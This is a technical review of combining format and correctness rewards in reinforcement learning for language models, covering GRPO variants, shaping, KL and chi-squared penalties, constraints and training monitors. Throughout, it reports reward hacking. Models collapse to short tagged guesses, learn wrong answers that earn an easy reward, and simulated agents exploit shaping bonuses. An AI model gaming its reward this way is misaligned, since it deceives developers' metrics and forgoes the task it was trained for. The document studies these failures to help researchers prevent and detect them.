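Yan and colleagues tested the sign rule with rewards for brevity and for avoiding repetition. These rewards take many values, so ties at zero should be rarer than with a format reward. The table shows how many theorems an 8-billion-parameter model proved, averaged over ten runs, and the average length of its output in tokens on MiniF2F, the easiest set.

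| Training | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench, of 360 | PutnamBench, of 644 | Tokens on MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 | 9,641 |
| GRPO, all rewards | 83.2% | 59 | 24 | 7,903 |
| Sign rule, all rewards | 85.3% | 62 | 31 | 9,008 |

The sign rule recovered the accuracy that GRPO lost with the combined reward, and slightly exceeded the accuracy of training on correctness alone, by about one problem out of 244 on MiniF2F. Its output was only 7% shorter there, compared with 18% for GRPO with all the rewards, but 46% shorter on MathOlympiadBench. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because each method trained on the mix of easy and hard problems that suited it best, with 30% hard problems for the sign rule and 20% for the two GRPO runs.

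The full GDEPO method solved 46 PutnamBench problems, up from 25 for the untrained model. Without the sign rule, its other two components reached 41. One keeps sampling until a correct proof appears, up to a limit, and the other repeats the update on problems that needed the extra samples.

### Runs in which separate normalization failed

Li and colleagues ran MO-GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the same tests where the plain sum had collapsed. The table again shows the share of new problems that a Qwen3 model solved at least once in four tries.

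| Easy reward | Model | Correctness only | GRPO on the sum | No division | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.151 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.132 | 0.148 |
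| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.372 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

Neither method helped much. With the brevity reward, MO-GRPO's models wrote the same nine-token guesses as before.

This can happen, for example, when a model still works its problems out and a group of eight responses has six long correct solutions, one long wrong one and one short wrong guess. Under the plain sum, the guess and the correct solutions all score 1 and get an advantage of +0.35. Under MO-GRPO, the guess gets −1.62 for being wrong but +2.47 for being short, because brevity is rare in this group and MO-GRPO magnifies rare outcomes. The guess's total is +0.85, while each correct solution gets only +0.19.

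Li and colleagues' theorem about symmetric rules doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because its advantage depends on more than the total reward, so they computed its behavior in their simplified model of safe responses and serious attempts. In that model, η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that a serious attempt succeeds otherwise. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, serious attempts can hold their lead only if η is above 0.18. With ρ = 0.8, η has to exceed 0.49, and with ρ at 0.75 or below, no η up to 0.6 was enough. Even above the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting mix. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, for example, safe responses took over from a start of 50% serious attempts, 20% safe responses and 30% null responses. MO-GRPO is therefore safest where developers need it least, on easy problems where one response can often earn both rewards.

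Verma had no more success with separate normalization on the search agent. Verma's method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, shares the acronym GDPO with Liu and colleagues' method but is a different algorithm. It normalized the agent's five rewards separately. None of its four versions beat Verma's existing gated reward. One crashed, one ran out of memory at around step 213, and one had learned nothing by about step 250.

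Verma argues that the rewards' separate signals contradicted each other because the rewards were correlated. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, rewards cancel only when they conflict, and rewards that rise together reinforce each other. Some of the rewards did conflict here, because an agent that searches thoroughly answers better but is penalized more for searching. Verma also argues that the correctness signal was diluted, which fits the formula. With five unrelated rewards of equal weight, the advantage has a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each. The gated reward had given correctness priority over the other four.

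These failures don't contradict the gains in tool calling and translation, because the setups were very different. In translation, the two rewards had very different spreads but mattered about equally, a mismatch that separate normalization corrects. In tool calling, the correctness reward gave partial credit, and good format didn't conflict with it. Li and colleagues used two pass-or-fail rewards on the same scale, so there was no mismatch to correct, and they chose easy rewards that conflict with correctness on most problems. Verma's baseline used a gate, whereas Liu and colleagues' tool-calling baseline was an ungated sum.

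Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO but not GDPO, the method from Liu and colleagues. With equal weights, the two methods differ only in the batch step, which doesn't change the sign of any advantage, so GDPO would probably be vulnerable too. But the batch step did affect whether some runs converged, and unequal weights would let GDPO prioritize correctness, which MO-GRPO cannot do.

### Giving each reward its own tokens

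All these methods end with one number per response, which applies to every token in it. Keeping the advantages apart until the update would allow the format advantage to fall on the tags and the correctness advantage on the reasoning and the answer. In the worked groups, this would have the following effects:

- **All correct:** the response with the missing tag gets −1.5 where the tag should have been and 0 on "17 × 6 = 102".
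- **All wrong:** the well-formatted response gets +1.5 on its tags and 0 on "17 × 6 = 112".
- **Mixed:** the badly formatted correct response gets +0.5 on its solution, and the wrong response gets −1.5 on its solution and +0.5 on its tags.

Every advantage now has the right sign, whatever the format weight. None of the methods that give the whole response a single advantage do this while still rewarding format.

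Separate advantages are easiest to assign when the response has clearly marked parts. The blockwise approach that Pavlenko and colleagues proposed relies on a known boundary between two blocks, the solution and the stated confidence. A stated confidence of 90% scores well after a right answer and badly after a wrong one, so comparing its score with those of the whole group would partly measure the solution again. It is fairer to compare it only with responses whose answers had the same outcome.

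Zhai and colleagues wanted to direct rewards to the relevant tokens without relying on marked blocks. Where they could check their measure of relevance, it gave roughly 30% of its weight to the tenth of the text that the program reads. If an update divided a reward's credit in the same way, each relevant token would get about four times as much as each of the others, but 70% of the credit would still go to irrelevant tokens.

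Some rewards don't naturally belong to specific tokens. A missing tag has no tokens, so the penalty has to fall on whatever the model wrote instead. Every token adds to a response's length, so a brevity penalty has to apply to the reasoning too.

The cause of a formatting mistake can also come well before the mistake. If a long solution reaches the token limit before closing its tags, a penalty at the cutoff doesn't teach the model to plan a shorter solution. Similarly, the math model that kept breaking the format rules of *Logic-RL* by writing blocks of Python had decided to use code before it broke the format. A penalty confined to the markup wouldn't discourage that decision. This would protect correct solutions written in code, but the model might keep breaking the format.

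## General defences against misspecified rewards

Researchers studied faulty rewards long before anyone trained language models with rewards for format and correctness. Some of the defences they developed limit which bonuses a developer can add, some limit how far the policy can move, and others only detect problems. Most were designed for rewards that score behavior wrongly. When format and correctness are rewarded together, credit can be misassigned even if every score is accurate, so these defences only partly apply.

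### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to speed up learning, but it can backfire. An early agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it. For a language model, the state is the text so far. A bonus F never changes which policy is best if it has the form

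F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, gives each state a number, and γ is the discount on future rewards. They also proved the converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a worse policy come out on top, unless the developer knows something more about the task.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses over a whole response add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All responses to a prompt start from the same text, and in the theory they all end in the same state, so the sum is the same for every response.

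A bonus for final format breaks this rule. Let the potential be 1 once a response has closed its "think" tag correctly, and 0 before that and in the end state. Potential-based shaping then adds 1 when the tag closes and subtracts 1 when the response ends, so a response gains nothing overall whether or not it closes the tag. A format bonus adds the 1 without subtracting it later, so the wrong answer 112 in correct tags gains a point on the correct answer 102 with a missing tag.

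Potential-based shaping avoids both under-crediting and over-crediting, but only because it adds no net reward for format. Under GRPO it has no effect, because every response in a group gets the same total bonus. It could help only an algorithm that credits each step separately.

A bonus can look like shaping without meeting the condition. The prediction rewards that ruined the household agent telescoped, but their total still depended on how well the agent predicted at the end.

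*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly argues that one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores best, even though the agent can't collect them repeatedly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that developers who let a language model design bonuses either use the potential form or explain why they need something more general.

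*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for a reward that gives some correct responses a bonus. Every correct response gets at least a fixed base amount, and no wrong response gets more than zero. But the minimum for correct responses applies before the format penalty. With a base of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, a correct response in bad format could score −0.5, below the 0 for a wrong response in good format. The paper's conclusion that correct responses consistently get higher advantages is guaranteed only if the penalty is smaller than the base. Even then, if all four responses in a group are wrong and only one avoids the penalty, that response gets an advantage of +1.5.

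### Correctness first, or format as a threshold

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes another approach, which ranks the objectives by priority. If correctness ranks first, format matters only between policies with equal correctness. A policy with 61% accuracy and no formatting then beats one with 60% accuracy and perfect formatting. No weighted sum reproduces this ordering for all policies, because a large enough gain in format outweighs a small enough loss of accuracy.

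Exact ties are rare, so the method allows a small tolerance τ. For neural network policies, it works roughly like this:

1. Train on correctness until it levels off at some value k.
2. Train on format, with the condition that correctness stays above k − τ.
3. Enforce the condition with an adjustable weight on correctness, which rises whenever correctness falls too low.

In practice, both kinds of training run at once, with format trained at a slower rate. The researchers prove that their algorithms converge to policies that respect the ranking, under technical conditions that a large language model wouldn't meet exactly.

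They tested the idea in three small simulations where safety came first and performance second. In one, an algorithm became the safest but never earned any reward for performance. In another, where the task was to steer a car through a busy intersection, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver. The lexicographic algorithms still improved on performance, which the paper describes as failing gracefully.

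With that fallback, a language model would learn the format on problems it can't solve. This is harmless if the model keeps trying to solve them. But the condition protects only accuracy the model already has, so a model that starts near 0% could learn to give correctly tagged guesses without violating the condition.

The method also protects only average accuracy, not each response. A format update can still penalize a correct answer for a missing tag, and the weight on correctness increases only if overall accuracy drops. A lexicographic objective therefore limits the damage from both errors but doesn't eliminate them.

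Constraints set a required level for a reward instead of ranking the rewards. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) apply them when several learned reward models score the same response. Each model is a useful guide only up to a certain score, beyond which higher scores stop meaning better text. They found that these points depend on how the reward models correlate, so a developer can't safely measure each one alone. Their method keeps each reward within its useful range by adjusting its weight during training.

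*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The method first trains policies to maximize the reward without restraint and compares the scores with those of a more trusted model to find the reward score at which the two diverge. It then trains a policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

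An accurate format check has no such point, since a well-formatted response is well formatted at any score. A developer could still require good format in, say, 95% of responses. The training reward would be correctness + ν × format, where ν rises while the share of well-formatted responses is below the target and falls while it is above. When ν reaches zero, format adds nothing to the reward and both errors disappear. Until then, the reward has the same errors as any other weighted sum.

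Li and colleagues tested a constraint of this kind with their rewards for brevity and negative answers. They required at least half of the responses to earn the easy reward, started ν at 0.5, and updated it after every batch:

ν ← max(0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share earning the easy reward))

The runs still collapsed, about as badly as under the plain sum. With the brevity reward, the two Qwen models solved 14% and 22% of new problems in four tries. With the reward for negative answers, they solved about 4%, and the two Llama models fell to 10% and 9%.

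Once the share passed one half, ν, the weight on the easy reward, fell to zero within about 20 steps, so the rest of the run rewarded only correctness. The models probably failed to recover because they were already giving nearly the same kind of answer every time, which left GRPO little to compare. Lowering ν gradually may also have had little effect, because the weight cancels in groups where every answer is wrong.

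These runs are weak evidence against constraints in general. Only about 5% of the Qwen models' problems had negative answers, so a policy could meet the target of 50% negative answers only by getting at least 45% of its answers wrong. The brevity target was also far above the 11% to 20% of responses that were short after training on correctness alone. The constraint applied to the easy reward and set no minimum accuracy. With the brevity reward, both Llama models still kept their accuracy above 60%, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone. Correct responses could usually meet a format target, but these experiments did not test such a target.

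### Staying close to the starting model

The penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model usually measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a starting model π₀, it is the average, over the policy's own responses y, of

ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

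If the format and correctness rewards are simply added, a correct response in bad format and a wrong one in good format both earn 1 point, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. If the correct one was twice as likely in the starting model, it stays twice as likely. The penalty doesn't favor the correct response, but in the ideal solution it does stop the wrong one from displacing it.

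How much this helps in practice depends on β. At β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by only 2.7. At β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is no restraint at all. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so these numbers are only a rough guide.)

Li and colleagues tried both values with the plain sum. At 0.01, the Qwen models collapsed as before, with single-try accuracy of 14% and 20% under the brevity reward and about 2% under the reward for negative answers. At 1, the models barely changed from their untrained versions, with accuracy of 5% to 7%. Li and colleagues didn't test an intermediate value, which might have worked better.

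*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely. It considers a reward equal to the true value of a response plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than that model.

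Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a response whose reward is too high by at least a million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 tries raises its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.00001 × ln(10⁷), or 0.00016. The policy is otherwise unchanged, so its responses are almost never any better.

Kwa and colleagues note that this can't happen with bounded rewards, which include pass-or-fail scores. If the total is never more than 2, raising the average by 0.5 means shifting at least a quarter of the policy's probability, which noticeably increases the KL divergence. They also found that the scores from two learned reward models looked mostly light-tailed. But their guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which is false for brevity because correct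 answers to hard problems tend to be long.

### A different measure of distance

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for replacing the KL penalty. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the starting model's behavior. They define reward hacking as training on such a proxy and ending with a lower true reward than at the start. By this definition, the Llama models that learned to give negative answers were reward hacking, but the Qwen models that learned to write nine-token guesses were not, because their single-try accuracy was even lower before training.

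Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Let r be the correlation, σ and σ̃ the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the starting model, and Δ and Δ̃ the changes in their averages. Then

Δ/σ ≥ (1/r) × (Δ̃/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence also measures distance, as the policy's average of π/π₀ − 1, but it grows much faster than KL. If a policy makes a response 100 times as likely, the value averaged for that response is 4.6 in KL and 99 in χ². A χ² penalty therefore discourages behavior that was very rare at first, such as answering a math problem in nine tokens, much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

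The bound applies to a reward that adds correctness and format. Suppose the starting model is correct half the time and well formatted half the time, independently. The unweighted sum then has a correlation of 0.71 with correctness, and the theorem suggests maximizing the increase in that sum minus 0.5 × √χ².

| Policy after training | Accuracy | Good format | Increase in total | χ² | Penalized score |
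|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always well formatted | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always correct | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always well formatted, less accurate | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.36 |

The penalty rejects the policy that lost accuracy, even though its total rose. Any policy that scores above zero must have become more accurate. But the penalty doesn't distinguish the policy that learned only format from the one that learned only correctness. It guards against the worst result of over-crediting but doesn't direct credit to the right responses.

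The theorem concerns the policy's behaviour over a whole task, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure by occupancy, the share of time the policy spends in each situation. This matters because small changes can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy at every step but led to dangerous glucose levels. The best penalty on individual actions left the true reward slightly below the starting policy's (−73.4 thousand against −72.6 thousand), while an occupancy penalty raised it to −47.6 thousand.

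For a language model that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so only the choice between χ² and KL remains. In a test that used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy, the median score was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL. Having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used, since training without one lowered the score from the starting model's 16.37 to 9.16. Occupancy could matter more for agents that search or call tools over many steps.

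### When the penalty works against the format

If the starting model rarely uses the required format, a penalty for moving away from that model also discourages the format. A user on the Hugging Face forum described a possible case in *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*. In small experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the format reward rose quickly and then levelled off at about 0.96. Training the same model on written examples brought it to almost 100%.

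The user suspected that the model's formatting would oscillate. Once every response in a group has good format, the format reward cancels out, but the KL penalty still pulls the model back toward its earlier behaviour. Format then gets worse, and the reward corrects it again.

The explanation is plausible, though the user didn't test it. The model doesn't have to swing back and forth. Under the formula for the ideal solution, a model that starts out using good format 10% of the time and gets 1 point for it would settle at about 94% with β = 0.2. Updating the reference copy during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, would weaken the pull away from the format, because the new copy already uses it.

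### Teaching the format first

A simpler way around the conflict is to start from a model that already follows the format. Shaping theory offers some support for this. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The proof doesn't cover GRPO, which keeps no such estimates, but it suggests that developers can put some of their guidance into the starting model instead of the reward.

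Supervised training teaches the model to predict the text of example responses that have the right layout. It doesn't score responses against each other, so it doesn't penalize a correct answer or reward a wrong one because of its tags. A program could make the examples from the model's own correct answers by repairing the tags without changing the reasoning.

This also makes a later format reward less disruptive. If the model formats half its responses properly, nearly every group of 16 contains both good and bad formatting. That falls to about 15% of groups when the model formats 99% of responses properly, and to fewer than 2% at 99.9%. The remaining mistakes can still get very large penalties, so it may be better to drop the format reward. If the answer checker reads only what is inside the answer tags, the correctness reward helps to keep those tags in place, and a KL penalty toward the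 newly trained model now favours the correct format too.

The direct evidence is limited. The forum post compares the two methods on one small model, with four responses per prompt. It reports results only for format, so it doesn't show whether the examples made the model better or worse at the task.

A prompt takes even less effort, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* needed no separate format reward when using one. But prompts don't always stay effective during training, as Lu and colleagues found when they removed their format rewards. A prompt seems most useful when the model already tends to follow it and the correctness reward depends on at least part of the layout.

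Prompts can also change what a model learns from being rewarded. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted behavior, which is meant to teach the model to do it only when asked. When format is rewarded, the training prompt might say that a quick guess in the right tags is fine. This doesn't change any of the advantages, so both errors remain. It might stop the guessing from spreading to other uses of the model, but it wouldn't give the model the problem-solving practice it missed.

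### Noticing the problem during training

If a developer can't prevent misplaced credit, the next best option is to catch its effects early. With learned reward models, disagreement between them is a useful warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) replaces a single reward model with several, so that a response can't score well just by exploiting one model's mistake.

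Ensembles do little for rule-based rewards whose scores are already accurate. If a response gives the wrong answer 112 in perfect tags, five accurate format checkers will all score it 1 and five accurate answer checkers will all score it 0. Averaging each set returns the same two scores, and adding the averages creates the same tie. Using several answer checkers could help if they miss different correct answers, but this would fix the correctness score without changing how it is combined with the format score.

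Pan and colleagues proposed a more general test, in which a detector is given a trusted policy that performs moderately well and must classify another policy as normal or abnormal without access to the true reward. They wanted such detectors because reward hacking can appear suddenly. With four of their nine faulty proxies, the true reward dropped sharply once the model passed a certain size. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones parked it on the ramp so that it wouldn't slow the others. The trend among the small models did not predict this change.

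A detector of this kind would need to ignore format changes that the developer wanted. A model that has just learned to use tags, for example, differs from its starting point in nearly every response.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a learned reward that scores each response on three dimensions of quality. During training, they track each dimension's share of the total variance in scores. If the shares drift too far from their starting values, the software lowers the weight of the dimension whose share has grown, raises the weights of the others and tightens the KL penalty. Their full method won 56.5% of comparisons on a standard chat benchmark, after adjusting for length, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. That comparison doesn't show how much these adjustments contributed.

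The same alarm could fail badly with pass-or-fail scores. The variance of such a score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that pass. Suppose a model starts with 10% of its responses correct and 50% well formatted.

| Run | Accuracy | Good format | Correctness's share of variance | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 26% | 0 |
| Healthy | 50% | 99% | 96% | 1.13 |
| Hacked | 2% | 99% | 66% | 0.35 |

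The healthy run triggers a stronger warning than the hacked one, because the format reward stops varying once the model masters the format. The automatic correction would then lower the weight on correctness and raise the weight on format.

Mastery causes a similar problem when developers check the checkers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, look at a learned format checker that developers judge by how well its scores predict overall success, meaning a correct answer in the right format. The measure is the chance that a successful response gets a higher format score than a failed one, with ties counting as half. If q is the share of failures that are nevertheless well formatted, a perfect format checker scores

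1 − q/2

Early in training, many failures are badly formatted, and a format checker identifies them easily. Later, nearly all failures are well-formatted wrong answers, which the checker shouldn't be able to identify. On grade-school math problems, the share of well-formatted responses rose from 42% to 98%, and the success rate rose from 30% to 65%. The checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance, although it still separated successes from unboxed failures with 99.5% accuracy.

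A developer who saw that drop might retrain a checker that was working well. Retraining on fresh responses could make the checker worse, since those responses contain almost no formatting mistakes to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing a format checker on format failures and saving enough of them to do so.

The most practical safeguard is to log each reward separately, along with the share of responses that receive each combination of rewards. The log should also include accuracy on held-out problems, measured with a checker that accepts answers in any format.

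| | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | Average total | Accuracy, strict format | Accuracy, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.8 | 20% | 40% |
| Learned only format | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 1.4 | 40% | 40% |
| Lost accuracy | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, total reward and accuracy under the checker that requires the format have both risen, but accuracy under the format-blind check has fallen from 40% to 25%. The profiles show that some correct but unformatted responses, (1,0), have become wrong but formatted, (0,1). If the model had simply learned the format, they would have become (1,1).

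Profiles can also give an earlier warning than accuracy. In the collapsed math runs from Li and colleagues, the share of responses earning the easy reward rose before accuracy fell. A rise in well-formatted wrong answers isn't proof of trouble, though, because it also happens when a model improves the formatting of answers it would have gotten wrong anyway.

Even an accuracy check that ignores format can miss a collapse if the problems are too hard. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems of which it initially solved about 6%. Training on correctness alone raised this to 20.1%. Training on the plain sum of correctness and brevity rewards cut the typical response to eight tokens, yet accuracy still reached 17.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, this run would have looked moderately successful. Recording response length would have revealed the collapse, and so might a held-out set that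 included problems the model could already solve by working through them.
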